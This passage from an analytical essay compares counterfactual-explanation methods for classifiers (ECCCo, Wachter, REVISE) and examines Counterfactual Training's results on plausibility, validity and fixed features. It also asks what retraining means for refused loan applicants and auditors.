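ECCCo was more faithful than the Wachter method in every row, by 6% to 18% on the tabular data and by less than 2% on the digits. It was also more plausible with joint energy models, but less plausible with the ordinary models. On the credit data, its counterfactuals for the ordinary models were more than twice as far from real examples as the Wachter method's. Altmeyer and colleagues see this as the method working properly, since these models have not learned what real inputs look like. That interpretation is fair if an ordinary classifier's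 energies are meaningful, but models A and B show that they may not be.

The evidence that realistic methods hide the model's behaviour is weaker than the digit example suggests. By the study's own measure, REVISE was about as faithful as the Wachter method on the ordinary models, and on the joint energy models it matched or beat the basic version of ECCCo. (A variant of ECCCo that searches a simplified version of the data did better on housing, at 1.28, and tied with REVISE on credit.)

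Nearly all of ECCCo's effect comes from the energy term. On the ordinary housing model, removing the uncertainty term raised unfaithfulness from 3.69 to 3.70, while removing the energy term raised it to 4.03, almost the Wachter method's value.

The largest differences in the table are between models. Replacing the ordinary housing model with a joint energy model cut the Wachter method's unfaithfulness from 4.04 to 1.71, far more than any change of search method did.

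### Training the model on its own counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Training*, from January 2026, changes the model and keeps the gradient search. During each pass through the training data it does the following.

1. It draws a sample of training examples (5,000 for the real datasets), picks a random target class for each, and pairs each with a real example of that class.
2. It runs a gradient search from each example, for up to 30 steps by default. A counterfactual is mature once the model gives the target class enough probability, usually 0.5.
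3. It compares each mature counterfactual with its paired real example and adds a contrast term to the training loss: the energy of the real example minus the energy of the counterfactual. Reducing this term makes the real example more typical of the class and the counterfactual less so.
4. It reuses an immature counterfactual from each search as an adversarial example. This is the most heavily changed point at which no single feature has moved by more than a small limit, ε. The model has to keep giving this point its original label.
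5. It updates the weights to reduce the ordinary classification loss, the contrast term and the loss on adversarial examples, plus a penalty that stops the energies from becoming extreme.

As training goes on, counterfactuals that look unlike real examples should become harder to find. The contrast term then has less to correct.

Rules about which features can change limit the search in step 2. They also exclude from the contrast in step 3 any differences that they would prevent the search from removing. Suppose the counterfactual is at (0, 0), the real example is at (1, 1), and the wanted logit is a weighted sum. The slope of the contrast term with respect to each weight is the counterfactual's value minus the real example's, which is −1 for both features, so training raises both weights. If the second feature is fixed, the method sets the real example's second value to 0, to match the counterfactual.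 The slope for that weight is then zero, so only the first weight rises, and the model comes to depend relatively less on the feature that people can't change.

The paper proves this for linear classifiers, assuming each class is bell-shaped with the same spread and no correlation between features. For neural networks, it relies on experiments.

### What retraining gained

The experiments compare a small network trained in this way with the same network trained conventionally, using four synthetic datasets, four tabular datasets and MNIST. Both training and testing use ECCCo without its uncertainty term, so the results don't show how much the plain Wachter search would improve. In the table, negative changes are improvements, and an asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant. The validity columns are for searches that could change every feature.

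| Data | Implausibility | Distance, all features free | Distance, some fixed | Validity, conventional | Validity, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | −26% | +27% | −16% | 100% | 100% |
| Circles | −59% | −40% | −43% | 51% | 100% |
| Moons | −20% | −33% | −5% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | +2%* | −12% | −41% | 98% | 86% |
| Adult | 0%* | +5%* | −4%* | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | −11% | +33% | −44% | 100% | 100% |
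| Credit card default | −10% | −27% | +18% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | +22% | −66% | 100% | 94% |
| MNIST | −6% | +41% | +35% | 100% | 100% |

Plausibility improved on seven of the nine datasets, usually by about 10% on real tables. The paper also reports that implausibility fell by up to 90% on a second measure, which compares whole distributions. The 90% figure is for the synthetic circles, where both models' implausibility was so low that it rounds to zero. On the four real tables, including Adult, implausibility fell by 25% to 63% on the same measure.

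Some of the extra distance is welcome. The conventional digit classifier had very close counterfactuals because a few meaningless pixel changes could fool it, whereas the retrained one requires changes that look more like another digit. But the paper reports that average distances fell for most datasets when every feature could change, and its figures show a decrease for only four of the nine.

The results for fixed features are harder to explain. On the credit card data, retraining reduced the model's measured sensitivity to age to zero, as intended, but counterfactuals with age fixed moved 18% further away. On Give Me Some Credit, sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71, yet those counterfactuals came 66% closer. If lower sensitivity to age were the main cause of the shorter distances, both results should have gone the other way. The paper suggests that its sensitivity measure may not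 suit that dataset well, or that other parts of the training outweigh the protection.

Retraining also made the models much harder to attack. On some datasets, small adversarial changes reduced the conventional network's accuracy almost to zero, while the retrained network kept much of its accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered data barely changed except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. The paper suggests that the conventional model's higher accuracy there came from meaningless associations. That may be true, but the associations still held in the test data, and a lender that gave them up would predict less accurately.

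Training on counterfactuals from REVISE usually helped less than training on those from ECCCo, and was more likely to make plausibility worse. This also supports the idea of faithfulness. The result makes sense if the aim is to correct the model's mistakes, because REVISE avoids showing them.

### Why a third of the searches failed

On Adult, validity fell from 99% to 68%, and on the credit card data from 100% to 72%. Each test search ran for at most 50 steps. According to the paper, the drop is expected because the training is designed to remove valid but implausible counterfactuals. The paper adds that more or larger steps would raise validity again.

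Both explanations could be partly right. The adversarial part of the training teaches the model to keep its label when no feature changes by more than ε. Wherever this succeeds, any counterfactual has to change at least one feature by more than ε, and a search with a fixed number of steps may end before reaching one. More steps would solve that problem, but they would not help if the search has stopped in a flat region or at a local minimum, or if a counterfactual no longer exists.

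The paper predicts that longer searches would help, which would be easy to test by repeating the failed searches with 500 steps. Because these networks have a single hidden layer of 32 units, an exact solver like that of Mohammadi and colleagues might determine which people have a counterfactual at all.

The failures also affect the reported distances, which are averages over valid counterfactuals only. On the credit card data, the 27% reduction in distance covers only the 72% of searches that succeeded. If counterfactuals for the other 28% were, on average, 1.7 times as far away as the conventional model's average, there would be no overall reduction.

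The paper's third defence is that validity isn't the only thing that matters. It cites Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano's argument that a valid counterfactual is of no practical use if it is too hard to act on. But someone whose search ended at step 50 can't tell whether her options are too hard, nonexistent or just undiscovered.

### Which model does the explanation describe?

Only a model's owner can retrain it, not a refused applicant, or a regulator or journalist who has access only to the model's outputs. Retraining also requires thousands of searches in every pass through the data, which Altmeyer accepts may take too much computation for larger models. In tests on synthetic data, the method worked just as well when it began halfway through training, which saves some of that computation.

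Retraining also changes the model, so a counterfactual for the new model may be false for the old one. Suppose the bank from the earlier sections retrains its score, and the weight on income falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while the weight on years in the job rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The applicant who earns £20,000 after one year in her job is still refused. Her nearest counterfactual under the new score is an income of about £34,400 and almost nine years in the job, but with those values she would still have been refused under the old score. The new counterfactual is therefore false for the decision she might want to contest, however realistic it looks, though it is the right one to give her if she wants to apply again and the bank now uses the new score.

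The owner's choice of fixed features can also shift the burden between groups. *Counterfactual Training* warns that a model that relies more on education or type of employment may be harder for disadvantaged people to satisfy. Fixing age may achieve little if another feature is a close substitute for it.

### Auditing a model and advising a person

Altmeyer recommends that explanations be "faithful first, plausible second", and that researchers hold models responsible for plausibility instead of choosing explanations that look good. This seems right for an audit, since a search confined to realistic digits would probably miss the 9 that the network classifies as a 7. The plain Wachter method is useful here because it finds strange inputs close to real ones. ECCCo instead shows what the model treats as a typical member of the class, and is most informative when the model has been trained so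 that its energies are meaningful.

An auditor still has to decide whether accepting a strange input is a fault. Models A and B both accept (10, 10) with near certainty, although no real example is near it. If the two clusters are equally common, both models are right about 92% of the time, and no classifier could do better. Their confidence about (10, 10) matters only if such inputs might turn up, for example through fraud or faulty data. The 9 is more serious because it is almost identical to a real image and has an obvious correct label.

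A faithful counterfactual from a poor model may be worthless as advice. Altmeyer writes that it is hard to think of a case where advice should be plausible or affordable but need not be faithful. But a valid, realistic and permitted change is useful to an applicant even if the model would also approve loans for people who could not exist.

Counterfactuals that barely cross the decision boundary can also harm the lender. The thesis simulates what happens when many people follow their counterfactuals and the model's owner then retrains it on their new data. The model's predictions generally got worse, though the damage tended to be smaller when the counterfactuals were more plausible. The simulation assumes that everyone follows the advice exactly and that the owner counts them all as genuine successes, so it shows a bad case rather than a typical one. The simplest remedy it tests is to require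 a higher predicted probability before accepting a counterfactual. According to the thesis, this can fail when a model is highly confident far from its training data. A threshold of 99% would rule out (0, 0) under models A and B but still allow (10, 10).
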